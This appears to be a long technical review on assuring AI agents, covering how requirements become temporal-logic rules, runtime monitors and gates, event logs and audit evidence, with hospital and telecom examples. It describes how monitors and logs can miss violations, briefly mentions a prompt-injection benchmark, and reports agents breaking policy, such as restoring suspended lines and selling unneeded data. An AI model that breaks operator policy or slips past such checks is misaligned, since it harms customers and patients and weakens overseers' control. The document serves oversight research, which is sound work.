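# Connecting requirements, simulation, runtime monitoring and audit evidence for AI agents

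## The four parts of an assurance stack and the missing connections

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. A hospital assistant that looks up a patient's chart, drafts advice and files a follow-up task is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Organisations that want good grounds for relying on an agent can write down what it must and must not do, test it in simulated situations before release, monitor it while it runs, and assemble documents that let an outsider check the result. Joined together, these four parts would make up an assurance stack. Methods exist for each part, but it is hard to show that a test from March, an alarm from June and a statement in the September file all concern the same requirement, so that an auditor can compare them.

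With agents, the thing to judge is a sequence. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of methods for validating agents, define a trajectory as a finite series of steps in order of time:

$$\tau = ((s_0, a_0, m_0), \dots, (s_T, a_T, m_T))$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, and $m_t$ contains details recorded with them, such as the tool's name, the time, the data version or a handover to a person. These details need only be enough to reconstruct why a step happened and what effects it had outside the system. An agent can reach the right answer through an unacceptable trajectory, for instance by overwriting a database entry along the way. It can also take different trajectories from the same starting point, because the model's outputs vary and tools are not always available.

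A deployment is the combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any one of them creates a different deployment, even if the product keeps its name. For example, if a supplier changes what a tool returns, last month's test results are for a deployment that no longer exists.

### What each part contributes

A requirement states what the agent must, may or must not do, and is linked to the hazard, policy or legal duty that motivates it. Some requirements can be written as a logical formula, but others, such as "escalate appropriately", need a lot of work before anyone can check them. Requirements are the standard for judging test results, which otherwise only describe what the agent did.

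A scenario is a simulated situation built to test one or more requirements. It lets developers repeat rare or dangerous cases as often as needed before release without hurting anybody.

Runtime monitoring covers the real deployment, including circumstances no tester anticipated. It starts from an event record, a structured log of the agent's proposed and executed actions, tool results, approvals and timestamps. A monitor reads these events during a run and compares them with a requirement or an expected pattern. A gate is a monitor placed before execution, so it can block a proposed action.

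The audit documents let an outsider examine the results. A claim is a statement about a deployment. Evidence is a recorded result that should support the claim, together with the deployment, the test set or period, and the assumptions under which the result holds. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) similarly counts an evaluation as assurance evidence only when it has a scoped claim, a configuration, a time window and an intended decision attached. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that the result should also state which changes or observations call for restriction or renewed validation. An assurance case is the structured argument that links a top claim to sub-claims, evidence and assumptions, and it is usually called a safety case when the claim is about safety.

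Two kinds of entry in such a case deal with the passage of time. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity attached to a particular claim, with a threshold that casts doubt on the claim if breached. A revalidation trigger is a change or observation that makes existing evidence insufficient until someone renews it.

An assurance ledger is a table that lists every requirement with its evidence and marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The ledger in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) matches each piece of evidence to a deployment, a test suite and a distribution of cases, and does not allow evidence from one deployment to be used for another. Finally, the audit package is the full set of claims, evidence, records and change history given to a reviewer who did not build the system.

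### How far research has joined the parts

Mirto and colleagues concluded that integration is still missing. In their reading, most papers on monitoring specify a local safeguard but not a stack that runs from requirements through simulation and runtime evidence to documents fit for an audit. They found a complementary gap in governance, where regulations and guidance specify what a developer must show but not how to test and monitor an agent to show it.

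This is based on a systematic mapping study, which classifies and counts publications without pooling their results. Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for papers first made public between January 2019 and March 2026. They screened 4,767 unique records, added 49 candidates from citation searches and informal sources, read 555 papers in full and kept 262. They assigned each of these one main concern and tagged it with every kind of evidence it contributed. Two of the six kinds of evidence are most relevant here.

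| Main concern of the paper | Papers | Contributing a runtime monitor | Contributing an assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on tasks | 105 | 8 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 61 | 32 | 3 |
| Several agents interacting | 47 | 10 | 0 |
| Regulation and audit | 35 | 6 | 20 |
| Validity over time | 14 | 2 | 8 |

Behaviour is the largest research area, with 105 papers, 97 of which contribute a benchmark (a scored set of tasks). Only 14 papers focus mainly on whether evidence stays valid after updates, drift or accumulated memory. Monitors are concentrated in the safety papers and assurance cases in the regulatory ones. Only six of the 35 regulatory papers contribute a runtime monitor. From this, the reviewers drew the open design question of how to connect monitored traces to documented regulatory claims in a chain that someone can review.

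One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected records, so the size of the selection error in these counts is unknown. A second reviewer independently assigned the main concern of all 262 papers and agreed with the first on 226, but only one person coded the evidence tags. The team did not appraise the quality of the studies, so the 97 benchmark papers could all be weak. Excluding papers found only in the IEEE Xplore database would reduce the regulatory row from 35 papers to 6.

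Some cells are sparse because of how the papers were coded. The coding rules put any paper whose central output is an assurance argument in the regulatory row, which partly explains the zero for assurance cases in the behaviour row. Each paper also counts only in the row of its main concern, so a safety paper whose monitor produces excellent audit records is not counted in the regulatory row. The six in that row is therefore not a count of the monitors an auditor could use.

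A more basic problem is that the coding did not record whether a paper joins requirements, simulation, monitoring and audit documents. It covered each paper's concern, evidence, study type and eight attributes of the system, such as memory and tool use. The conclusion about missing integration is therefore a judgement by people who read many papers, and it is consistent with the counts but not measured by them.

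In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted 355 papers by stage of software development, counting some papers in more than one stage. Testing and assurance had 215 papers, architecture 127, implementation 76, maintenance 49 and requirements 26. Roughly two thirds of the papers contribute to a single stage, and none covers all five. They also recorded 172 links, cases in which a paper uses the output of one stage in another, and classed 135 of them as implemented or evaluated. None of those 135 links goes from maintenance back to requirements or architecture, so they found no study that had built or tested a way for problems in operation to lead to a revised requirement.

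The screening here was more reliable because two authors judged the records independently. However, the main collection includes only papers with some sign of publication or acceptance, which excluded 1,043 eligible preprints, whereas 111 of the 262 papers in the mapping study are preprints. Ge and colleagues also put simulated tests and runtime compliance checks under the same heading, so a paper that joined the two might not be counted as a link. Both surveys found a great deal of work on testing and comparatively little on what happens to evidence after release. Neither reports how many papers carry a single requirement through all four parts, which would be the most useful figure.

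### An example from hazard to claim

Mirto and colleagues sketched a complete chain for an agent that supports patients after surgery. They invented the episode and its thresholds as illustrations, and they warn against using the numbers in real deployments. The documented part is earlier research in which physicians found that language models gave some unsafe answers to patients' medical questions. That research covered single answers rather than agents at work.

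The hazard is advice based on outdated clinical data. The resulting requirement is that medication advice use only data at most 60 minutes old. A test scenario deliberately gives the agent an old laboratory panel. In every trajectory, simulated or real, the details $m_t$ include the timestamp of each source. A monitor computes the time from that timestamp to the decision and compares it with the limit. If the time exceeds 60 minutes, the gate blocks the step until fresh data arrive, and the system logs the block. The final claim is that the agent issues medication advice only on data at most 60 minutes old. The scenario results, monitor logs and intervention records together support this claim, which lapses when the tool's data format or the freshness policy changes.

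In the invented episode, a patient reports a new symptom and the agent retrieves a kidney panel that is 105 minutes old. The monitor should stop the run there, but Mirto and colleagues also describe what would happen without that block. The agent classes the symptom as routine discomfort, although it gives a different class when the run is replayed with the complaint reworded. It drafts a change of medication without alerting clinical staff. Its memory records the episode as resolved, with no link between the advice and the chart data behind it, and the follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses the shift handover. Every component can still pass its own tests. The retrieval tool returns well-formed records, the classifier meets its accuracy target on its test data, and the message reads well.

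The claim covers only the panel's freshness. The failure to alert staff would happen with a fresh panel too, so a perfect freshness record would not make the advice safe. A recent value can be wrong, and some old values, such as a date of birth, remain valid. A panel that is 55 minutes old at retrieval can also exceed the age limit before the advice goes out, so a monitor that checks only at retrieval would enforce a weaker rule than the one in the claim.

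### Six activities that people confuse

People often use "monitoring" to mean quite different kinds of work. Mirto and colleagues distinguish six activities and argue that treating them as one hides gaps. The right-hand column below extends their medical example.

| Activity | Question it answers | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What is happening? | The log shows a panel 105 minutes old |
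| Anomaly detection | Does this differ from the expected or learned pattern? | Panels normally arrive much sooner than this one |
| Formal verification | Does a model of the system satisfy a property in all its behaviours? | A proof that the modelled gate never passes data above the limit |
| Intervention | What limits harm now? | Block the advice |
| Recovery | How does the system return to a safe and valid state? | Fetch a new panel, or hand the patient to a nurse |
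| Evidence generation | What supports the claim, and does it still hold? | Scenario results and logs, filed under the freshness claim |

An anomaly detector trained in a clinic where panels routinely arrive two hours late would not flag a panel that took 105 minutes, even though that breaches the requirement. In a clinic where panels arrive within ten minutes, it might raise an alarm at 40 minutes, which is not a breach. A proof covers only what the model contains, so it does not cover a tool that reports the wrong timestamp. Blocking a message leaves the patient without an answer until a recovery step follows. A log of ten thousand blocked messages is not yet evidence for the claim, because it does not include the deployment, the period or the number of cases the monitor missed.

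This scheme has no row for the freshness check. The check compares one observed run with a stated requirement, so it is neither a statistical comparison nor a proof about all behaviours. The established name for this is runtime verification. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* describes runtime verification as checking observed executions and distinguishes it from model checking, which verifies an explicit model. Most of the monitors that matter for a requirement-based claim do runtime verification.

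### What a missing connection costs

Suppose the hospital has all four parts but lacks the connection between requirement and simulation. Its test suite may contain hundreds of patients who all have fresh panels, so the agent can pass without the 60-minute rule ever being tested. A subtler problem arises when the simulator and the monitor measure the age of the data from different starting points. If a blood sample is drawn at 9:00, the result is filed at 9:50 and advice is issued at 10:20, the data are 80 minutes old counted from the draw, and the gate should block the advice, but only 30 minutes old counted from the filing, and the gate should allow it. If the simulator counts from one time and the monitor from the other, both can work as designed, but the hospital can't learn anything about the gate from the test result.

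The usual gap between simulation and runtime is that the running system enforces less than the developers checked. One example is TraceFix, a method by Ge and colleagues that uses a formal model to test the rules by which several agents coordinate, and repairs the violations it finds. Its runtime monitor enforced the declared coordination operations and access to shared resources, but left the order of steps to prompts, which the agents may not follow. Properties that held in the formal model may therefore not hold in operation.

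Records made for engineers are often inadequate for auditors. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents' records support tracing, points out that whoever operates an agent can usually edit, truncate or reorder its log afterwards. This hardly matters in debugging, where the same party writes and reads the log, but it does in an audit, where a different party reads it. Protecting the log from tampering is not enough, because an authentic log can still contain a wrong inference about which source led to which action.

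An intact log can still lack information that operators and auditors need. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses simulated medical evacuation, where an aircraft under a protective medical emblem may not carry materiel outside its medical function. It requires every refusal to include the obligation behind it and the evidence that produced it, because the human operator becomes responsible for accepting or overriding the refusal. If a log entry reads only "blocked", the operator has no basis for that decision, and an auditor can't count the block as evidence for any particular claim.

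The last connection runs from changes in the world back to the claim. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* separates technical events, which alter the evidence a system produces, from policy events, which alter the meaning of evidence that has not changed. In the hospital, a software update that switches the timestamp from draw to filing is a technical event. The monitor keeps reporting compliance, but it now measures a different quantity. Lowering the limit from 60 minutes to 30 is a policy event. The old logs remain accurate, but some runs they show as compliant would fail the new rule. Unless the assurance stack links these events to the claim, the file will still contain a complete, well-argued case for a deployment or rule that the hospital has replaced.

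## Requirements that tests, monitors and claims can share

To find out which claims a policy change affects, the hospital needs a list of separate requirements, each with a known origin. Policy documents rarely provide such a list. They mix rules with background and advice, and one sentence can contain several rules or none. The hospital can turn such a text, or a hazard that no policy mentions yet, into a checkable requirement in five steps. It identifies the hazard, states when the rule applies, states what the rule requires, names the events the rule refers to, and records the rule's source and version.

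### From a hazard to a checkable sentence

To identify hazards, safety engineers in fields such as aviation use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for harm that arises from interactions between parts even when no part has failed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books a treatment appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the agent and every tool works.

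The analyst starts by listing everyone affected, including people who never use the agent, such as the other attendees. The analyst writes down what each of them values and restates it as a loss, so privacy becomes the leak of private information. The analyst then identifies the behaviours that could cause each loss and decides which losses justify a requirement. In the example, this gives two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify the other attendees of any change.

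Doshi and colleagues then turned these into specifications over tool calls. The second became a rule that every update must be directly followed by one email to each attendee. This changes the meaning slightly, because "promptly" is about time and "directly followed" is about order. An agent that updates the event, waits a day and then sends the emails meets the specification but fails the requirement. They checked the specifications on a model of the tools in Alloy, a program that searches all runs up to a fixed length. Alloy found leaks when the model had no policies and none when policies were added. They did not test a running agent, and the result assumes that private data is labelled correctly.

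*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that themselves perform hazard analysis. One hazard is emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved. The analysis works from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to constraints. It produces 29 principles, each linked to the code that enforces it, so an engineer who changes that code can look up which hazard the change could reintroduce.

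*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) uses a fixed sentence form to restate requirements from skills, which are reusable instruction documents for agents: "When (condition), the agent shall (observable behaviour)." For example, "Always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python" becomes "When adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas". A language model proposes the sentences. People then discard those based only on background text, split compound ones and correct the conditions, keeping a link to the original passage. Stating the condition separately prevents a common counting error. If the agent never adds calculated values, the result is "not covered", whereas a checker without the condition might record a pass.

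Storing a rule's source with the rule takes little work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a compiler that turns written policies into gates, stores the exact policy sentence in each rule and returns it to the agent with every refusal. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) labels each rule by whether it came from the policy document or from a tool server's code. An auditor needs that label because a rule taken from code may have no basis in the policy. Each rule should also record the policy's version, because a new definition elsewhere in the document can change what an unaltered sentence means.

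### Always, eventually and at some earlier point

Many rules for agents concern the order of events, which temporal logic expresses with a few operators. At any step of a finished run, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") means that condition $p$ holds at that step and every later one, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") means that $p$ holds at that step or a later one, and $\mathbf{O}\,p$ ("once") means that $p$ holds at that step or an earlier one.

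Take a phone company whose agent must never restore a suspended line after a record has shown that its contract ended. The rule comes from a customer-service benchmark, where an agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs to which it applied. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* writes $e(\ell)$ for "a returned record has shown an ended contract for line $\ell$" and states the rule as:

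$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\big(e(\ell) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))\big)$$

In words: at every step and for every line, if a record has shown an ended contract, then the agent doesn't execute a restoration of that line from there on. This forward-looking form suits an auditor with a complete log, who finds the record and searches the rest of the run. It is no use to a gate at the moment the record arrives, because it concerns actions that have not happened yet. The backward-looking form starts from the restoration:

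$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\big(\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell)) \Rightarrow \neg\mathbf{O}\,e(\ell)\big)$$

The backward form requires that whenever the agent restores a line, no record up to and including that step shows an ended contract for it. On finished runs, this is equivalent to the forward form, since both exclude exactly the runs in which such a record comes before a restoration or at the same step. If the record appears at step 10 and the restoration at step 28, the violation can be found by checking forward from the record or backward from the restoration. Replacing "executed" with "proposed" in the backward form gives a condition that a gate can check before allowing the call.

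The gate then still needs the record from step 10 at step 28. Some policy languages don't provide for that. Mondl and colleagues used Cedar, which judges each request by itself, and they name rules about the order of actions as a limitation. Another component must store the history and supply it along with the request.

Writing the formula also reveals a decision that is easy to miss in the English sentence. Suppose the customer renews the contract at step 20 and a new record shows it as active. The rule still forbids restoration for the rest of the run because an earlier record showed the contract as ended. The policy owner has to decide whether that is too strict.

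### What the record shows and what is true

The formulas above are about records. "Never restore a line whose contract has ended" is about the world, and the two requirements come apart in ordinary situations:

| Situation | Rule about the record | Rule about the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The contract has ended and the agent has read a record showing it | Forbids restoration | Forbids restoration |
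| The contract has ended but the record is out of date | Allows it | Forbids it |
| The customer has renewed but the record still shows the old end date | Forbids it | Allows it |
| The contract has ended and the agent never opened the record | Allows it | Forbids it |

A better checker can't remove this difference. Two runs can have identical logs even though the contract has ended in only one of them. Any checker that reads only the log must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* proves this in general and lists the rule about the true contract as unaddressed, because none of its methods has access to the true state.

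Companies can narrow the gap by requiring the agent to read the line's record before restoring it, as the same telecom policy does. This deals with the last row of the table. For the two middle rows, we have to assume that the company's records are current. A claim about contracts therefore depends partly on a database that the agent's developers may not control, and the evidence should list that assumption.

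### Prohibitions, duties, delegation and vague goals

A prohibition is the easiest kind of requirement to enforce, because a gate can block the forbidden call. Its wording still matters when information is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish a rule that blocks a call while a condition holds from one that blocks it until a condition holds. If nobody has looked up the record, "Do not restore if a record shows an ended contract" lets the call through, while "Do not restore until a record shows an active contract" blocks it. They prefer the "until" wording for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

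A duty to act is harder to monitor and enforce than a prohibition. "Run a diagnostic after every repair" means that each repair is eventually followed by a diagnostic, so a monitor can't report a violation until the run ends, because the agent might still comply. A gate can't enforce the duty either, since refusing calls doesn't make the agent run the diagnostic. Adding a deadline lets a monitor raise an alarm during the run. Engineers can also block a later action until the diagnostic has run, such as closing the repair ticket, but this has no effect on an agent that leaves the ticket open.

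Limits on delegation specify which tasks an agent may pass to which other agents. A hospital might allow its agent to pass appointment scheduling to another agent but keep medication questions with clinical staff. If the first agent may not change a prescription and asks a second agent to do it, checking the first agent's own tool calls will not reveal a violation. Mirto and colleagues therefore want systems to attribute every action to an agent and to the path of delegation that led to it.

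Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are not yet requirements, but some parts can be made checkable: which symptoms always go to a nurse, how quickly, and what the agent must not do in the meantime. The telecom rules, for example, require the agent to attempt a solution before handing a customer to a person and to send a fixed sentence afterwards. An agent can obey both rules and still hand over the wrong customers. The rest of the goal needs human or model judgement, and should be a separate item in the list of requirements, with its own, weaker evidence.

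### Bounding behaviour without scripting it

Mirto and colleagues propose partial contracts, which state what an agent must do, must not do and may delegate, along with rules for updating its memory, and leave everything else open. A fixed sequence of steps would be simpler to check, but it would defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is to let it find its own way to the goal. In their invented industrial example, an agent diagnosing a motor drive must verify the version of its sensor data before it recommends any change of settings. Two replays of the same fault can use the tools in different orders, and both are acceptable as long as the version check comes before the recommendation.

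When several agents work together, each agent's contract also needs assumptions about the others. It guarantees that the agent's outputs will meet certain conditions if the messages it receives meet certain others. Mirto and colleagues call for additional rules on when such local guarantees imply a property of the whole system, because two agents that each keep their contract can still compete for the same resource.

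They also propose to store each contract as one specification object, from which software would generate the test oracle (the procedure that decides whether a test run passed), the runtime monitor and the assurance claim. For the phone line, such an object might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The company restores service that it has no contract to provide |
| Source | Telecom policy, with section and version |
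| Applies when | A returned record has shown an ended contract for the line |
| Demand | The agent does not restore that line |
| Events | Line record returned, restoration proposed, restoration executed |
| Test oracle | The forward form, applied to finished runs |
| Gate | The backward form, applied to each proposed restoration |
| Claim | The named deployment never restores a line after a record has shown its contract ended |

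The proposal is a research agenda, and Mirto and colleagues present it as their own interpretation of the literature. It would prevent mismatches like the hospital's over the age of a blood sample, because the simulator and monitor would use the same definition. But any mistake in that definition would spread to all three products, which would then be consistent but wrong. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* shows a small version of this risk. Two separately written checkers agreed on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run, but both used the same reading of the rules, so their agreement is evidence that the code is right, not that the reading is.

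### How often translation goes wrong

Language models make it cheap to write formal rules. A coding agent translated 607 policies for *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agent policies at the operating-system level, for about three cents each. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. However, a rule can compile and still mean the wrong thing. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy more usefully, as the probability that the output is equivalent to the formula the user intended.

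The results are much worse on that kind of measure. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. Between 63% and 83% of first attempts were correct, depending on the model. Only two of the recorded errors were syntax errors. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly formulated basic statements (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement, which is especially dangerous in a monitor.

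One requirement allowed manual override except during two named conditions, and models translated it correctly in only 17% of attempts. A typical wrong formula stated that override is permitted when neither condition holds. That is true, but it does not restrict override when one of the conditions does hold, so a monitor built from it would not flag a forbidden override. The formula should have stated that if override is permitted, neither condition holds. Models repeatedly reversed this implication, so a majority vote over several translations would probably have kept the error.

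Results from other studies differ on which part of a formula is most likely to be wrong. *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool for everyday constraints, had most of its errors in the names of basic statements, a few in missing logical connectives, and none in temporal operators. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found nearly the reverse on 112 aerospace requirements. Models identified the basic statements well but combined them badly, for instance by reading "unless" as plain negation. The difficulty of the sentences probably explains much of the difference. Error rates also vary with the target language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a language for planning problems were correct in meaning. This is only one benchmark, and the review gives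 the lowest certainty rating to seven of its nine main conclusions.

The closest evidence on agent policies comes from Yu and colleagues, who work for a company and evaluated their own compiler. They had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of a customer-service benchmark. Structural defects appeared in 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for retail. "Authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Another candidate rule required the customer's confirmation to look up a flight. Simple checks against the list of tools catch these defects without using a model again.

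Such checks don't catch a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the compiler produced a rule forbidding payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over old transcripts. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. If transcripts exist, replay is a good way to find rules that are far too strict. It can't show that a rule is too lenient, because a rule that never fires may be too weak or may never have been broken.

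A high block rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent, which Hong and colleagues had drafted with a language model and expanded through STPA. The resulting rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, in one set of recorded runs on ordinary clinical tasks. Mondl and colleagues interpret this rate as a sign that the translated rules cover more than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. Some of the blocks could equally come from rules that are stricter than the policy, and the block rate can't distinguish stricter rules from broader coverage.

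Another way to check rules is to compare each one with its original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model judges whether the sentence states the extracted rule. It found 94.6% of 650 inserted errors and wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct rules. Inserted errors, such as a swapped actor or action, may be easier to find than the ones models make themselves. People still do the final review in some projects. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted 45 rules from three benchmark policies and reviewers corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two of the finished rules are stricter than the policy, and the evaluation separately counts the calls they stop.

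None of these methods can supply a condition that the policy left out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each relevant policy sentence has at least one formal rule representing it. This check finds sentences without rules, but finding hazards that the policy doesn't mention requires a different search.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

One objection to formal rules is that an agent can obey all of them and still behave badly. In one of the recorded telecom runs, the agent checked a customer's usage twice, found that 8.7 of 15 gigabytes had been used, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for two dollars. The amount was within the limit, the agent had looked up the price, and it had checked usage first as the rules required, but it ignored the result of that check.

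The reply is that this failure reveals a missing requirement, which someone can now write down: sell extra data only after a reading that shows the allowance is used up. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* includes a simple check for this requirement, which found five sales that violated it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also supports the reply. It finds that most existing agent benchmarks specify no verifiable safety or security requirements, but that simple rules can enforce many of the requirements the others specify. It accepts that some requirements will still depend on a model's judgement.

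The reply works less well for failures that are hard to express as a rule about a single run. An agent should give the same advice when a patient describes the same symptom in different words, but no formula about one run can state that requirement, because checking it means comparing several runs. Someone can also mislead an agent with a selection of true facts. Checking each fact separately would find nothing false, so the requirement would have to cover where the facts came from and what was left out.

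The assurance ledger in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* has an entry for rules outside its inventory and marks them as unaddressed. This keeps readers from assuming the inventory is complete, but it does not show how many rules are missing. Hazard analysis can find some of them before release, as can examining combinations of skills for rules that no single document states. Failures in operation should be the best source of missing rules, but there is not yet a process for feeding findings from maintenance back into requirements.

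## What an agent's records must contain

Even a well-formulated requirement cannot be checked if the record of the run lacks the facts it depends on. The phone company's log did not have enough information to determine whether a contract had really ended, and a better formula would not have helped. An organisation should therefore use its list of requirements to decide what to record.

### When no checker can be right

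Let $z$ be a complete run, including everything that happened around the agent, and let $q(z)$ be the part of it that reaches the record. Let $f(z)$ be the true answer to whether the run meets a requirement. A checker is a function that receives only $q(z)$. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* proves that a checker that is right about every run exists if and only if

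$$q(z) = q(z') \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(z') \quad \text{for all runs } z \text{ and } z'$$

If two runs produce the same record but only one meets the requirement, no checker that reads only that record can be right about both. If no such pair exists, each possible record has one correct answer, and a table listing those answers would be a perfect checker. Building that table may be impossible in practice, because the condition guarantees only that the record contains enough information.

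It makes no difference whether the checker is a formal monitor, a language model or a human auditor. If one of the two runs is very rare, a checker can still be right almost all the time, but its verdict is an estimate, and someone has to measure how often it is wrong.

What counts as the record depends on who is checking. The agent has only the text it has produced and received so far, while an auditor has the whole log and perhaps extra data, such as a list of faults that testers inserted. The auditor may therefore be able to check requirements that the agent can't.

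### Complied with, violated or undecidable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel result for auditors. It allows three outcomes when someone checks a policy against a record: the agent complied, the agent violated the policy, or the question is undecidable. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the outcome is undecidable, however many events the system logs. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a deep result, but it means that one missing field can make a whole class of policies uncheckable.

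Take the rule that an agent may delete a file only after the user has approved the deletion of that file:

| Entries in the log | What the system is built to log | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for file 7, then deletion of file 7 | Tool calls and approvals | Complied with |
| Deletion of file 7 | Tool calls and approvals | Violated |
| Deletion of file 7 | Tool calls only | Undecidable |

The last two logs are identical. In the bottom row, the user may have said yes in a chat window that the system did not log. A missing entry is evidence of a missing approval only if the system would have logged one, so the auditor also needs a reliable description of what the system logs. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open measurement problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. For approvals, the system could log every request and whether it was approved,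 refused or never answered.

Too little detail has the same effect as a missing entry. If the log contains "approval given" and "file deleted" but no file names, the user may have approved a different file. But a missing field sometimes does no harm. If a complete list of actions contains no deletions, the run obeys the rule whatever the user approved. Read literally, the proposition in *Auditable Agents* is too strict, because it would make even this run undecidable.

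### What existing datasets record

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed stored runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against temporal formulas. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails and other content can hijack an agent. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one and end in a harmful action. R-Judge is a set of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues also counted how many runs contained the information that rules about history need:

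| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or records | 6,899 | 483 | 571 |
| With an explicit approval | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| With an identifiable recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| With an identifiable object | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| With real timestamps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five rules tested required an earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. Since the logs contained almost no approvals, the rules in effect flagged actions by type, and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, because sending email and moving money are part of the agent's normal work.

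Approvals could not have occurred in AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone. Kekatos and colleagues define an approval as a response to a proposed action, and the user has no turn in which to give one. An approval field in the log would therefore always be empty. A policy could count the opening instruction "pay this invoice" as approval for that payment, but this rule would have to be explicit, and the checker would have to match the payment to the instruction.

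STAC allows up to five user turns, so approvals are possible. The six approvals in the table come from a search of tool names. A strict search of user messages finds permission in 39 chains, but it comes before the harmful step in only three.

Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs, averaging 7.08 user turns, of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells agents to get confirmation before they change anything. In 1,039 runs (52.5%), the user explicitly gives permission before the change, each time in reply to a message in which the agent made no tool call. None of τ-bench's 26 tools is for approvals, so no one could tell from a log of tool calls alone whether the agent followed the approval rule, even when the user had clearly said yes. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't show how many the approval rules would catch once the log includes approvals.

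### Deriving the fields

The condition on identical records also gives a method for choosing fields. For each requirement, look for two runs that differ on it but would leave the same record, then add the field that separates them. Applied to the requirements discussed so far and a few similar ones, the method gives this schema for each event:

| Field | Two runs that look alike without it |
|---|---|
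| Actor, with any delegation | The agent changes a prescription, or a doctor does |
| Proposed and executed action | A gate refuses to restore a line, or the restoration goes through |
| Arguments | The agent restores a line with an active contract, or one whose contract has ended |
| Result | A lookup returns an active contract, or an ended one |
| Time of the event and of the data | The agent gives advice on a blood test 50 minutes old, or 105 minutes old |
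| Data type | An email contains the new time of a meeting, or a diagnosis |
| Source | An account number comes from the bank's records, or from the text of an email |
| Approval, with its issuer and object | The user approves this payment, or a different one |
| Versions of model, prompt, tools and policy | The data limit is 60 minutes, or 30 |
| Requirement identifier | None: it links a verdict to the list of requirements |

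Every event also needs a run identifier and a position in the run. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields, including the state before and after each action. Their list omits versions and a requirement identifier, which are needed here to tie evidence to a particular deployment and claim. The minimal schema depends on the requirements. A company with no rules about time could drop the timestamps, and one with rules about account balances would have to add the state.

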